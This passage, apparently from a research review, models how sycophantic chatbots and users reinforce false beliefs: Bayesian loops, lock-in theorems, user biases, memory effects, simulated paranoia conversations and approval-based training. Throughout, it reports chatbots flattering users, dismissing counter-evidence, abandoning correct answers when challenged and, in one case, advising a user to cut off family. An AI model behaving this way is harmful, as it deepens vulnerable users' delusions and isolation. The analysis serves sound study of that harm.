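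The restraint in the symmetric case also pulls the user's belief toward 50%, whatever the truth is. Ghosh and colleagues say that below the threshold the user acts as "a rational Bayesian integrator", but a Bayesian with no new evidence would keep her belief, even an extreme one. The user's own tendency favors the truth only when r₂ exceeds r₁, and a modest difference then gives a lot of protection. If r₁ is 0.4 and r₂ is 0.6, so that she would settle at 40% credence in the falsehood without a chatbot, the false stable state appears only when g exceeds about 1.68. With the values swapped, she would settle at 60% even without a chatbot.

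Outside evidence enters as one more term, −kμ, where μ is how strongly the sources a chatbot cites favor the truth and k is how much weight the user gives them. In the worked case with g = 1.5, the false stable state disappears if kμ exceeds 0.33. Weaker evidence does surprisingly little. A steady kμ of 0.2, about three-fifths of what is needed, lowers her credence from 83.5% to 80% and leaves her there. If the evidence is strong enough for long enough, she crosses to the other side, and she stays there after it stops. Raising g from 1.5 to 2 almost triples the evidence she needs, to 0.90. (These numbers are calculations from the equation.)

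This term assumes that the sources are independent of what the user believes. A factual sycophant picks sources that suit her beliefs, and Ghosh and colleagues represent this by making μ proportional to −H. The evidence then adds to the gain instead of opposing it, and the loop becomes stronger the more she trusts cited sources.

### Adding other people

A month later, the same researchers put many such users into a social network in *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026). In their model, each person's belief also moves toward those of her neighbors. A few well-connected "teachers" ignore everyone else and move toward the truth at a steady speed. They derive a tipping time, when the false stable state vanishes and the average belief starts to escape from it.

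It also compares spending a fixed budget on many slow teachers with spending it on a few fast ones. It concludes strongly in favor of a few fast teachers, but the derivation supports that only if the teachers start out more convinced of the falsehood than the average person is at the tipping point. If they start closer to the truth, the same formula favors reaching more people slowly.

Another difficulty is that the main demonstration uses a default gain of 1.0, while Ghosh and colleagues' own condition requires at least 1.13 for two stable states. The simulated people drift into the falsehood because of their built-in rates, 0.8 toward it and 0.4 away from it. With no chatbot and no outside evidence, they would still settle at 67%.

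The network equation is more useful for estimating how much influence from other people one user needs to avoid a stable false belief. If the earlier user with g = 1.5 and r = 0.5 has friends whose confidence in the claim stays fixed at 10%, her false stable state disappears once the strength of their influence reaches about 7% of the chatbot's gain. This weak influence is enough because the model makes their pull on her belief proportional to the disagreement, which is large here.

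Real friends may have less influence on someone who disagrees with them that much. Sterzer and colleagues suggested that other people come to seem unreliable as a delusion takes hold, and Torres cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. If the belief weakens the user's links to other people, this restoring force fades as she comes to need it. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* adds that isolation and reduced access to human support may lead people to use chatbots for longer in the first place. Friends who share a false belief can also keep someone in it, because conformity pulls people toward their neighbors' view whether or not it is true.

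### The lock-in theorem

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, prove a general result about people and AI systems that learn from each other. In their model, all participants estimate the same unknown number. In each round, each participant takes a noisy measurement of the number and reads some of the others' current beliefs, then averages the measurement and those beliefs, weighting each by its precision so that more confident sources count for more.

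Each participant mistakenly treats the others' beliefs as independent of her own. A user tells the chatbot her estimate, the chatbot works it into its answer, and she counts the answer as new evidence. In the next round she expresses more confidence, the chatbot's answer reflects it, and she counts that answer as new evidence too. This is Jardri and Denève's circular inference, except that the loop runs through a chatbot instead of through levels of one brain.

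For one user and one chatbot, precision grows as follows:

user's precision = precision of her own measurements + λ₂ × chatbot's last precision

chatbot's precision = precision of its own measurements + λ₁ × user's last precision

λ₂ is how much the user trusts the chatbot. At 1, she takes its stated confidence at face value; at lower values she discounts it, and at higher values she thinks the chatbot is more reliable than it claims to be. λ₁ is how much the chatbot trusts the user. Each trip around the loop multiplies precision by λ₁λ₂.

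In larger groups, the trust matrix lists how much each participant trusts each of the others. Its *spectral radius* is the factor by which the echoes eventually grow or shrink at each step. By the theorem, if the spectral radius is below 1, everyone's belief converges to the truth with probability 1. If it is above 1, the probability that they all do is zero. (The printed theorem refers to each participant's private average, which always converges, but the proof is about the combined belief.) For one chatbot with N − 1 users, the spectral radius is √((N − 1)λ₁λ₂).

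For a single pair, lock-in therefore requires λ₁λ₂ to exceed 1. If the user and chatbot each take the other's stated confidence at face value, the product is exactly 1 and their beliefs still converge to the truth. Lock-in requires at least one of them to treat the other as more reliable than its stated confidence implies. Much less trust is needed in a large group. With 100 users, λ₁ and λ₂ need only be slightly above 0.1, though Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust less as the group grows.

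To see the effect of the threshold, suppose that the user and chatbot have each taken 100 measurements, 200 in total, and that λ₁ and λ₂ are equal. The table, calculated from the equations above, shows how many measurements it would take to justify the user's confidence.

| Trust on each side | Measurements that would justify her confidence | Actual measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 910 | 200 |
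| 1 | 5,050 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 million | 200 |

She is overconfident in every row, even those where she eventually gets the right answer. At 1.1, the echoes grow so fast that later measurements barely change her estimate, which stays close to its value after the first few dozen.

An estimate like that may be only slightly wrong. At a trust of 1.1, its typical error is only about 0.15 times that of a single measurement. The theorem guarantees that the belief will not be exactly right but does not specify the size of the error, so "lock-in to a false belief" covers anything from a tiny error to a delusion. Higher trust gives more weight to the earliest measurements and makes large errors more likely.

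The theorem also applies only loosely to a single conversation. Qiu and colleagues meant it to describe a chatbot that learns from its users through training, and λ₁ is the strength of that learning. Within one conversation, the user's belief reaches the chatbot through the text instead. In the model, every user also receives new, unbiased measurements forever, whereas Brooks could not measure whether his mathematics was sound.

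Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 agents, all run by a small language model, and an "authority" that learned its views from them. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group converged near one extreme. This is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers instructed the agents to take an unambiguous stance and gave them opinions without any evidence.

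Language models make the double-counting error themselves. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models to judge probabilities from a set of reports. They then relayed the same piece of evidence eight times, with labels showing that each report repeated an earlier one. The models' log-odds shifted by about 1 on average, equivalent to moving from 50% to 73%. Training the models to track where each report came from cut the shift by around 90%. In a simulated loop where more confident answers caused more repeats to come back, this training also reduced three measures of error by between 65% and 91%. Ordinary conversations don't have such labels, so a chatbot would first have to work out which of the user's points were originally its own.

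### What pulls a belief back

Chandra and colleagues' user learns about the world only from the chatbot, so any pull toward the truth must come from its impartial replies. It is easy to add outside facts of the same quality, each supporting the truth 60% of the time. When π is 0.5 and the user is nearly certain of the falsehood, she would need two such facts for every chatbot reply just to stop drifting further. When π is 1, she would need five. Few people who spend 300 hours with a chatbot also read that much from elsewhere. (This assumes that she gives evidence for and against her belief equal weight.)

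One strong piece of outside evidence is more practical. To bring her from 99% down to the 60% tipping point, it would need a likelihood ratio of 66 against the falsehood, equivalent to ten ordinary replies combined. A flat rejection from a source she trusts might be that strong. Brooks's recovery fits this pattern, since Gemini's verdict changed his mind after weeks of his own doubts had failed to. But if she returns to the same chatbot while still above the tipping point, the model predicts her belief will tend to climb again.

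Other people normally supply, unasked, much of the evidence that corrects a person's beliefs. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) uses the phrase "echo chamber of one" for conversations without this correction. It also cites an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, in which users built on beliefs the chatbot had validated but rarely used it to test them against reality. Qiu and colleagues mention two further forces against lock-in, people's own fact-checking and abilities that an AI system acquires independently of its users, but leave open how these interact with the loop.

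The strength of nearly all these forces is unknown. Researchers have estimated π, and Chandra and colleagues use a rough figure of 50% to 70%, which would put a naive user's tipping point between 54% and 60%. Nobody has measured how much the facts available on a typical delusional topic favor the truth. Ghosh and colleagues chose illustrative values for the echo, the love of flattery, the two rates, the weight given to sources and the pull of neighbors, and their unit of time doesn't correspond to hours or days. Qiu and colleagues' λ₁ and λ₂ are also free parameters. The formulas show what raises or lowers a threshold, but nobody can yet use them to determine which side of it a particular person is on.

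Even without such numbers, the models make different predictions about what happens when a user stops talking to the chatbot and learns nothing new from anyone else.

| Model | What pulls belief toward the truth | After the user stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | The chatbot's impartial replies | Belief stays where it is |
| Batista and Griffiths | Nothing | Belief stays where it is |
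| Ghosh and colleagues | The user's own tendency, if it favors the truth, and cited sources | Belief gradually returns to its level before the chatbot |
| Qiu and colleagues | The user's own measurements | Belief returns at once to what her own measurements suggest |

The right-hand column comes from removing the chatbot from each set of equations. The user in Qiu and colleagues' model recovers so quickly because she keeps her private evidence separate from what she has heard. It is hard to imagine someone doing this three weeks into a conversation.

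Clinical experience is mixed. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) write that a short break from the chatbot may weaken some users' conviction, while in other cases the delusion persists. They suggest that persistence may indicate an underlying vulnerability to psychosis that the episode has activated. A single model could produce both outcomes if people differ in how firmly they hold on to old beliefs. But people who take a break may also start sleeping again and talk to their families, both of which Morrin and colleagues recommend, so improvement after a break doesn't show that the loop alone was sustaining the belief.

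## What does a user's biased weighing of evidence add?

The users modeled by Chandra and colleagues and by Batista and Griffiths can become certain of a falsehood without favoring either side, so a spiral doesn't require a biased user. But real people are biased, and their biases change how sycophantic a chatbot must be before a false belief sustains itself.

The weighted updating rule from the research on delusions has room for most of them:

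new log-odds = a × old log-odds + w × log(likelihood ratio)

The user's retention factor is a and her evidence weight is w, and both are 1 for a Bayesian. If she jumps to conclusions, her w is above 1. If she has a confirmation bias, her w is larger for evidence for the view she already leans toward than for evidence against it, and c is the ratio of the larger w to the smaller. Rigidity corresponds to a = 1, which is not a mistake in itself. If a were above 1, her conviction would grow even if she learned nothing new.

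### Counting support for more than opposition

Take a user who is almost certain of the falsehood and voices it in every round. In Chandra and colleagues' settings, an honest reply supports the truth 60% of the time. A share 0.4 + 0.6π of all replies then supports her, and a share 0.6 × (1 − π) opposes her. If she gives each opposing reply only 1/c of the weight of a supporting one, the two sides balance when

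0.4 + 0.6π = 0.6 × (1 − π)/c

Solving for π gives the critical agreement rate, above which her false belief sustains itself:

critical π = (0.6/c − 0.4) ÷ (0.6 + 0.6/c)

When c is 1, this is the 16.7% already derived for an unbiased user. It falls to 7.4% when c is 1.25 and to zero when c is 1.5, where even an impartial chatbot can't reliably correct her. Out of 100 honest facts, about 60 oppose her and 40 support her, but she counts the 60 as if they were 40, so her belief wanders with no average direction. With any larger c, it tends to move further from the truth.

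The table shows the tipping point for users with different biases. It is a worked example that extends Chandra and colleagues' settings, and its values of c are not measurements.

| Agreement rate (π) | c = 1 | c = 1.1 | c = 1.25 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | none | 84% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 78% | 62% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Critical π | 16.7% | 12.7% | 7.4% | 0 |

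A tipping point of 50% means that any leaning toward the falsehood tends to grow. Reducing π to 10% would remove the tipping point for users in the first two columns but not for the others, so no single agreement rate is safe for everyone.

The value of c that defeats an impartial source equals the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is 1.5 here. It would be 9 if each fact supported the truth 90% of the time, but only 1.22 if each did so 55% of the time. A slight bias is therefore most dangerous when the evidence is weak or ambiguous.

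Confirmation bias may enter the loop twice. Dohnány and colleagues point out that confirmation bias in the people who rate replies can raise π during training. The user's own bias then lowers the π she can withstand.

The discount on opposing evidence can also start with the chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. Suppose a user brings in a critical article and the chatbot persuades her to give it two-thirds of its proper weight. Her log-odds then move by the same amount as if she had applied a c of 1.5 to that article herself.

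### First impressions

In *First Impressions Matter* (1999), the economists Rabin and Schrag modeled this kind of bias. The person in their model sometimes misreads evidence against her current view as evidence for it. She doesn't know she does this, and otherwise she updates by Bayes' rule. They proved that she will be overconfident, and that she may become nearly certain of a false hypothesis no matter how much evidence she receives.

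A user's bias can be expressed as a value of c. If she misreads one opposing fact in ten, nine count against her view and one counts for it, so the net effect is eight facts instead of ten. On average, that is the same as a c of 1.25. Misreading one in six is the same as a c of 1.5, and beyond that rate even an endless supply of honest facts no longer guarantees that she will learn the truth. If she starts undecided and misreads one in three, she has a 26% chance of ending up permanently wrong, even without sycophancy.

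One in six is also the agreement rate at which an unbiased user first has a tipping point. The two numbers match because the user's belief changes in the same way whether she misreads an opposing fact as support or the chatbot replaces that fact with a supporting fabrication. A reader could tell the two cases apart from a transcript, since the opposing fact would appear only in the first, but not from a record of her credence alone.

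Rabin and Schrag also found that the hypothesis a person favors is sometimes more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose that she misreads one in six opposing facts as support, has leaned the same way since the first fact, and has counted five facts for her view and four against. She thinks she is 60% likely to be right. But she read the four opposing facts correctly, while she may have misread some of the supporting ones. Someone who knew about her bias would give her view only a 48% chance of being right.

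### Wanting it to be true

Confirmation bias of this sort doesn't help explain how a sceptic such as Brooks was persuaded. A person who starts with 10% credence in an idea leans against it, so her bias gives extra weight to evidence that it is false. This makes it harder for her to change her mind, though the bias would make her new belief more stable once she had.

*Motivated reasoning* is a better candidate. Dohnány and colleagues describe it as thinking that leads to emotionally comforting conclusions. A user who wants her discovery to be real might give extra weight to evidence for it even while she doubts it. If she gives that evidence twice as much weight as the evidence against it, honest replies alone move her toward the belief on average, whatever her initial confidence in it.

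Sycophancy would then counteract her bias at first. With π at 0.5, her tipping point is 27%. Below that, the chatbot's agreement with her doubts outweighs her bias, but she loses this protection if she keeps raising the idea despite her doubts.

### Overreacting to everything

A high weight on all new evidence has a different effect. When a is 1, doubling w doubles every step in both directions, so the tipping point doesn't move, but the user gets past it faster and can get back faster. The table, calculated from the same settings, compares users who start at 50%.

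| | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Net supporting replies needed to reach 99% | 12 | 6 |
| Chance of ever reaching 99%, impartial chatbot | 0.8% | 8.8% |
| Chance of ever reaching 99%, π = 0.5 | 31% | 35% |
| Chance of later settling on the truth after reaching 99%, π = 0.5 | 0.03% | 1% |
| Average number of impartial replies needed to return from 99% to 50% | 60 | 30 |

Overreacting to evidence makes the largest difference when the chatbot is impartial, because a few misleading facts in a row are enough to make the user certain of something false. She also loses that certainty sooner. With a sycophantic chatbot, the overreacting user spirals only slightly more often, because the feedback loop between user and chatbot causes most of the damage. She is still very likely to stay wrong, but her chance of recovering is more than thirty times higher.

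Jumping to conclusions could therefore explain a belief that appears over a weekend. To explain a belief that lasts for weeks, a model needs something else, such as continued agreement, a c above 1 or very high retention.

### What weights people actually have

In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022) fitted the weighted rule to estimates made by members of the general public. In two online studies, 151 and 116 participants did a version of the beads task with boxes instead of jars, giving a new estimate after each of eight beads. Inaccurate estimates could cost them money.

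Participants tended to have a retention factor below 1. Ashinoff and colleagues, for example, simulate a person with a retention factor (a) of 0.88 and an evidence weight (w) of 0.51 for beads with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. That weight is close to the average in their laboratory's earlier beads task, where the middle half of participants had values between 0.31 and 0.66. People seem to give weak evidence about half the weight they should and to lose some of their earlier conclusion with each new bead.

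A person with these weights could not spiral to 99%. Each reply adds at most 0.21 to her log-odds, and she loses 12% of the total each time, so even endless agreement would take her only to 85%. Her belief would not sustain itself at a lower level either. Near 50%, the loop gain is π × w × 0.405/2, which is 0.10 if every reply is sycophantic. A small shift in her belief would grow only if this gain plus her retention of 0.88 exceeded 1, and the sum is 0.98.

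However, she is close to the point where a false belief could sustain itself. With the same evidence weight, this could happen if her retention factor were above 0.90 and π were 1, or above about 0.97 if π were 0.5. Some of Ashinoff and colleagues' participants had a retention factor above 1. For someone with a retention factor of 1.05 and the same evidence weight, a false belief would tend to grow once it passed 70%, even if every reply came from an impartial chatbot.

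Retention may also be higher in a conversation than in the laboratory. Ashinoff and colleagues found evidence that people discount their earlier beliefs because they remember them imprecisely. A chat leaves a written record, and a chatbot that keeps restating the user's conclusions may remind her of ones she would otherwise half forget. Participants also had to report a new estimate after every bead, and earlier research found that people favor recent evidence more when they do this than when they report only once at the end.

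If the laboratory value did apply, any reply would lose half its effect on a user within six more replies. A correction at the end of a session would then have an unusually large influence, but a few agreeable messages the next morning would undo it. Ashinoff and colleagues found that the bias toward recent evidence nearly disappeared when supporting and opposing beads were evenly mixed. A sycophantic chatbot instead supplies long runs of evidence on one side.

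The clinical results conflict. Among Baker and colleagues' 24 patients, those with more severe delusions had higher retention (a correlation of 0.46). They also tended to have lower evidence weights, but that correlation of −0.30 could easily be chance. In Ashinoff and colleagues' second study, which recruited extra people with unusual beliefs, those with more unusual beliefs had lower retention (a correlation of −0.25). Their first study, in which few people scored high on unusual beliefs, found no relationship. Jardri and colleagues' patients over-counted new evidence, which looks like a high w in this equation.

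Forgetful people might pick up strange ideas easily, while people with high retention keep them. That would explain both correlations, and the user at greatest risk would be one whose retention rises as she becomes absorbed in an idea. But these studies didn't follow anyone over time, and Baker and colleagues say they don't know whether what they measured is related to how delusions begin.

Neither sample provides a value of c for a belief that someone cares about. With beads, Ashinoff and colleagues found the opposite of confirmation bias. People moved further in response to evidence against their current view, because forgetting reduces the effect of a supporting bead and adds to the effect of an opposing one. With the illustrative weights, a supporting bead would raise someone's confidence from 70% to 72%, while an opposing one would lower it to 63%.

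Experiments with boxes of beads test beliefs that few people are attached to. *Active information sampling in health and disease* concludes that reasoning biases tend to be stronger with emotional or self-relevant material, and that healthy people who are prone to delusional thinking also jump to conclusions. In *Bayesian reasoning with emotional material in patients with schizophrenia*, the patients' estimates were especially inaccurate with the weaker 60:40 evidence. A user's weights for her own life's work could therefore be well inside the dangerous range even if her weights for beads are not. A c of only 1.25 would halve the critical agreement rate.

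### Choosing what to weigh

A user can also bias the evidence before she weighs it. Batista and Griffiths trace this to a habit that Peter Wason demonstrated in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would typically try 8-10-12. The actual rule was any increasing numbers, so 8-10-12 followed it too and didn't show that her guess was too narrow, as 1-2-3 would have.

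Psychologists call this a *positive test strategy*. When the thing someone is looking for is rare, checking where it ought to be is an efficient way to learn. But the strategy becomes misleading when the source returns only what they asked for. In research by Leung and Urminsky that Batista and Griffiths cite, people searching online used terms that matched their hypothesis, such as "caffeine health risks" rather than the neutral "caffeine health effects". They neither recognized the bias in their searches nor corrected for it.

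A chatbot can take this further because it writes an answer and doesn't have to find an existing page. If someone asks for the three best arguments that her theory is right, an honest chatbot may supply them. She could take into account that she asked for them, just as the informed user takes flattery into account. If she doesn't, and she is already nearly certain, each leading question has the same effect on her belief as a sycophantic reply. Asking one leading question in six would be enough to give her a tipping point with an impartial chatbot.

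These effects combine. Write s for the share of her questions that ask only for support and m for the share of opposing facts that she misreads. For a nearly certain user, a false belief sustains itself when

(1 − π) × (1 − s) × (1 − m) < 5/6

If π, s and m are each 6%, the product is 0.831, just below 5/6. The chatbot is then far less sycophantic than currently estimated, the user rarely asks a leading question, and she reads 94% of the opposing facts correctly. At these rates, any one of these faults would be harmless on its own. The condition assumes that the three are independent, but someone who misreads opposing facts may well ask leading questions too.

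Users can also reject an answer they dislike. Dohnány and colleagues note that a person dissatisfied with a chatbot's manner can give it new instructions or start a new conversation. Suppose a user ignores any answer from an impartial chatbot that goes against her belief, and asks a second time. If she were nearly certain of her belief, she would then get a supporting fact 64% of the time, as she would with the factual sycophant that picks from two facts. She would need to do this with five out of every twelve unwelcome answers to create a tipping point, which could happen even if every statement the chatbot made were true.

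## How does the chatbot's side of the loop change during a conversation?

In the models so far, only the user changes. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot responds to the user's latest opinion, but its agreement rate is the same in round 100 as in round 1, and nothing the user said earlier affects its replies. A real chatbot's replies depend on the whole conversation, on training that developers repeat with each new version, and sometimes on stored notes from previous conversations.

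### A tipping point that moves

Suppose that a user is 80% confident of a falsehood and π is 0.2. In Chandra and colleagues' settings her tipping point is 90%, so she drifts slowly back toward the truth, by an average of 0.04 replies per round. If π rises to 0.3 during the conversation, the tipping point falls to 73%, and she drifts toward the falsehood at the same speed. She has crossed the tipping point without changing her mind about anything. (These figures, like the others here that extend the model, are calculations from its settings.)

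Lowering π again may not undo the damage from a few days in which the chatbot was too agreeable. If her confidence has reached 95% by the time π returns to 0.2, it is above even the old tipping point and will tend to keep rising.

The agreement rate may also depend on how sure the user sounds, as Dubois and colleagues' experiment suggested. A chatbot might be impartial with an undecided user and become steadily more agreeable as she leans either way, until π is 0.5 when she is certain. Her tipping point would then be 77%. But anyone who tested this chatbot with neutral questions would measure an agreement rate of zero and conclude that there was no tipping point. Tests with more turns would help, but according to *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots encourage emotional attachment over many turns, most sycophancy benchmarks use a single turn.

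Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Paul Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy changes in response to the user's satisfaction, which speeds up spiraling and can make sycophancy emerge from the interaction itself.

### What goes into each reply

A chatbot's language model receives the conversation so far and any standing instructions from the company or the user. Dohnány and colleagues emphasize *in-context learning*, a model's ability to adapt to the text it is given without any change to its trained parameters. This can happen without the user stating a preference. In the preprint of their paper, they suggest that even typing "thanks!" instead of "thanks" reveals something that can affect later replies.

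This could help explain the simple model's least plausible feature, that a sycophantic chatbot always supports the user's latest opinion. Such a chatbot would have agreed with Brooks each time he expressed doubt. ChatGPT may have reassured him because its replies depended on the whole conversation and not just his latest message.

Suppose, then, that the sycophantic replies support whichever view the user has expressed most often. If that view is the falsehood,

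average step toward the falsehood = π − 0.2 × (1 − π)

Her present belief no longer appears in the equation. Whenever π is above one in six, the chatbot pushes her toward the falsehood on average, even if she has stopped believing it. Suppose π is 0.5 and a friend lowers her belief to 10%. A chatbot that followed her latest message would mostly reinforce her new doubts, but one that followed her history would return her to 99% in a little over 40 rounds on average. This assumes the history is long enough that her recent doubts don't change the majority. A real chatbot presumably falls between the two.

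Research on everyday conversations suggests that the length and content of the conversation history both affect how agreeable a chatbot is. In a study described in MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, length sometimes seemed to affect sycophancy more than content did, so months of talk about recipes might make a chatbot more agreeable about physics. But context made the models more likely to mirror a user's politics only if it revealed something about those politics, and users said the models had understood their views correctly about half the time. Misreadings would weaken the loop, because mirroring a view the user doesn't hold gives her no feedback on her own belief. They are less likely to protect someone like Brooks, who stated his theory outright.

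Stating a delusion outright may also make a chatbot more cautious. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes an experiment by Yeung and colleagues in which simulated users expressed increasingly delusional thoughts to several chatbots. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and more readily when the users only implied them. So π need not rise throughout a conversation. A long shared history may raise it while an explicit claim lowers it, and the outcome could depend on their order. This is consistent with Gemini responding differently to Brooks's story in an opening message than partway through a conversation.

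Chatbots also tend to give up correct answers too easily when users challenge them, which Dohnány and colleagues call *overcorrection bias*. This can stop an otherwise impartial chatbot from reliably correcting a false belief. Suppose 60 of every 100 impartial replies oppose the falsehood and 40 support it. A user who is almost certain of the falsehood challenges the 60 and disregards any that the chatbot withdraws. If it withdraws one in three, 40 replies remain on each side, and the chatbot can no longer reliably correct her. If it switches to endorsing her view when it withdraws a reply, one in six is enough to make the sides equal. The same tendency would help a user who challenged the replies supporting the falsehood, so its effect depends on which replies the user challenges.

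### Memory across conversations

Starting a new chat clears the conversation but not necessarily what the chatbot's software has stored about the user. In the systems that Dohnány and colleagues describe, the software keeps this material in a separate database, searches it during a conversation, and adds what it finds to the model's input. A user who returns with a neutral question may therefore get a reply shaped by the theory she was defending a week earlier.

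What the software retrieves matters as much as what it stores. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that developers might train the retrieval step on human preferences, which could give it something like people's biased recall. If users prefer replies that build on their successes, the software could learn to retrieve a user's breakthroughs more often than her doubts. They are speculating about how such systems could work and offer no measurements of this effect.

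Memory also complicates a sensible test for sycophancy. Ghosh and colleagues propose that an undecided user open several independent conversations, lean slightly one way or the other in each, and see whether the chatbot gives her conflicting evidence. If stored memory links the conversations, they aren't independent, and the chatbot may give consistent answers only because it supports her usual view in all of them. Switching memory off makes the conversations independent, but the test then measures how the chatbot treats a new user, and she needs to know how it treats her after three weeks of use.

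### Two copies of one model

Dohnány and colleagues tested their hypothesis of mutual amplification by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play the user and another play the chatbot. Every conversation opened with the user saying that colleagues hadn't invited her to lunch and asking whether they were trying to exclude her. The researchers wrote instructions for five kinds of user, with different degrees of workplace paranoia, and six kinds of chatbot, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. They ran each of the 30 pairings ten times, for 300 conversations of ten turns each. A third copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

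The researchers then estimated how well paranoia in one party's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message, controlling for the pairing, the position in the conversation and each party's own earlier paranoia.

| Lagged effect | Preprint (2025) | *Nature Mental Health* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's last message on user's next | 0.365 | 0.374 |
| User's last message on chatbot's next | 0.524 | 0.450 |

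Both effects are positive and statistically significant in both versions. In the preprint, a user's message that was one point more paranoid predicted a reply about half a point more paranoid.

The product of the two effects is the share of a change in the user's paranoia that comes back to her through the chatbot. It is 0.19 in the preprint and 0.17 in the published paper. By itself, a return of that size would soon die out. Whether the paranoia keeps growing depends on how much also carries over from each party's previous message to their next, which Dohnány and colleagues adjusted for but did not report in the article. If the carry-over were the same for both, it would have to exceed about 56% with the preprint's figures, or 59% with the published ones, for a small increase to keep growing. The lagged effects therefore show that each side influenced the other, but not that the loop could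 sustain itself.

The simulations also can't show how a person would respond. Both the chatbot and the user were copies of GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers had told the second copy to act like an anxious employee. Language models tend to match the tone of the text they continue, so two copies might follow each other's tone on almost any subject. The rater was also GPT-4o-mini and could share any quirks the other two had. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users provide little evidence about human thinking.

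The effect of the user on the chatbot is more informative, because a real language model produced the replies. But the estimate pools all six kinds of chatbot, including those that Dohnány and colleagues had instructed to reinforce paranoia. Adjusting for the pairing removes differences in how paranoid these chatbots were on average, but not differences in how closely they followed the user, so an ordinary chatbot might follow the user less. Dohnány and colleagues meant the instructions to imitate habits that a chatbot could acquire over a long conversation. They therefore assumed that it would acquire these habits and simulated what happens next.

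### How much one opinion moves a chatbot

A user's opinion can be evidence. If she says her negotiation is going badly, a chatbot that becomes more pessimistic about it isn't necessarily flattering her. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate reasonable changes like this from sycophancy. They asked language models for the probability of a claim, such as that a negotiation would succeed, an action was moral or a custom was acceptable in a given country.

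To check a model against Bayes' rule, Atwell and colleagues asked it separately for the probability that X is true, the probability of a piece of evidence E if X were true, and the probability of E if X were false. From these they calculated what its probability of X should be once it learned E.

Suppose a model gives X a probability of 40% and rates E as twice as likely if X is true as if X is false. By Bayes' rule, its probability for X after learning E should be about 57%. An answer of 70% would be an over-update, and 50% would be an under-update. This standard comes from the model's own answers, so it can be applied without knowing whether X is true.

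One study measured sycophancy by asking for the same probability in three versions of the prompt. The first contained no opinion, the second mentioned that a named person believed X, and the third had the user say "I believe X." The difference between the last two answers shows the effect of the opinion being the user's own.

GPT-4o-mini's log-odds rose by 0.398 on average when the user stated an opinion. They rose by 0.323 when the opinion was a third person's, so only 0.075 of the increase came from the opinion being the user's. The total shift for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was 0.152. For Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model with reported results, it was 1.161, almost entirely because the opinion was the user's.

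Atwell and colleagues therefore consider GPT-4o-mini only slightly sycophantic. The loop, however, depends on the whole shift, because in a private conversation the user is usually the only person giving an opinion. If the logarithms are natural, the shift of 0.398 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.49, so GPT-4o-mini gave a user's bare opinion about as much weight as one of the facts in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

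When a model in Atwell and colleagues' study had already over-updated, going beyond the Bayesian answer, and the user's opinion pushed it further, its error increased, significantly so for most models. This result is largely arithmetic, since an estimate that is already too high becomes less accurate if it rises. When a model had under-updated, the same push usually brought it closer to the Bayesian answer, which Atwell and colleagues describe as being right for the wrong reason. Across all cases, when they asked for each probability once, error rose significantly only for the two smallest models. The benchmark calculates the Bayesian answer from E alone and gives the user's opinion no evidential value, so some of what counts as error may be reasonable deference.

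Even so, the measured shifts suggest an update rule for the chatbot, which the simple models lack:

chatbot's log-odds = log-odds from the facts + s × (opinions for the claim − opinions against it)

Here s is the shift that one opinion causes. Atwell and colleagues tested single prompts, so their results don't show whether an opinion repeated ten times counts once or ten times. The difference matters a great deal. Suppose that there are no relevant facts, that the user and chatbot both start at 50%, and that the user states the same opinion in every message and takes the chatbot's stated probability at face value. The table shows how many replies it takes to make her 99% sure.

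| Who counts repetition as new evidence | GPT-4o-mini (s = 0.398) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (s = 0.152) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Never; she stays at 60% | Never; she stays at 54% |
| Only one of them | 12 | 31 |
| Both | 5 | 8 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's smaller shift gives the user much more time if only one of the two counts a repeated opinion again, but only three more replies if both do. Making a chatbot defer less to an opinion therefore helps less than stopping it from counting the same opinion again. Huang and colleagues' experiment with relayed evidence suggests that language models count repetition, though at less than full weight.

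Atwell and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama model to give answers consistent with its own earlier probabilities. One version of the training cut the user-specific shift from 1.163 to 0.120. But the shift in response to a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.657, so the total shift fell only from 1.161 to 0.776. The model treated users and third parties more alike, partly because it deferred more to third parties. By the definition in *BASIL*, this is a large reduction in sycophancy, but the training would weaken the loop much less.

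### Training on approval

Users' reactions can also change a chatbot for everyone, because developers train on user ratings, some of which are a thumbs up or thumbs down for a single reply. Such a rating measures how the reply felt at the time, but not whether the person was better off three weeks later. Dohnány and colleagues call the result of this training a *proxy failure*, which occurs when a system improves a measurable stand-in for a goal at the expense of the goal itself.

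A small preference for agreement can have a large effect over several rounds of training. Developers commonly train a model to earn high ratings while penalizing it for moving too far from its previous behavior. If a model can either agree or be impartial, the best compromise between these aims has a simple form:

log-odds of agreeing after = log-odds of agreeing before + (rating advantage of agreeing ÷ strength of the penalty)

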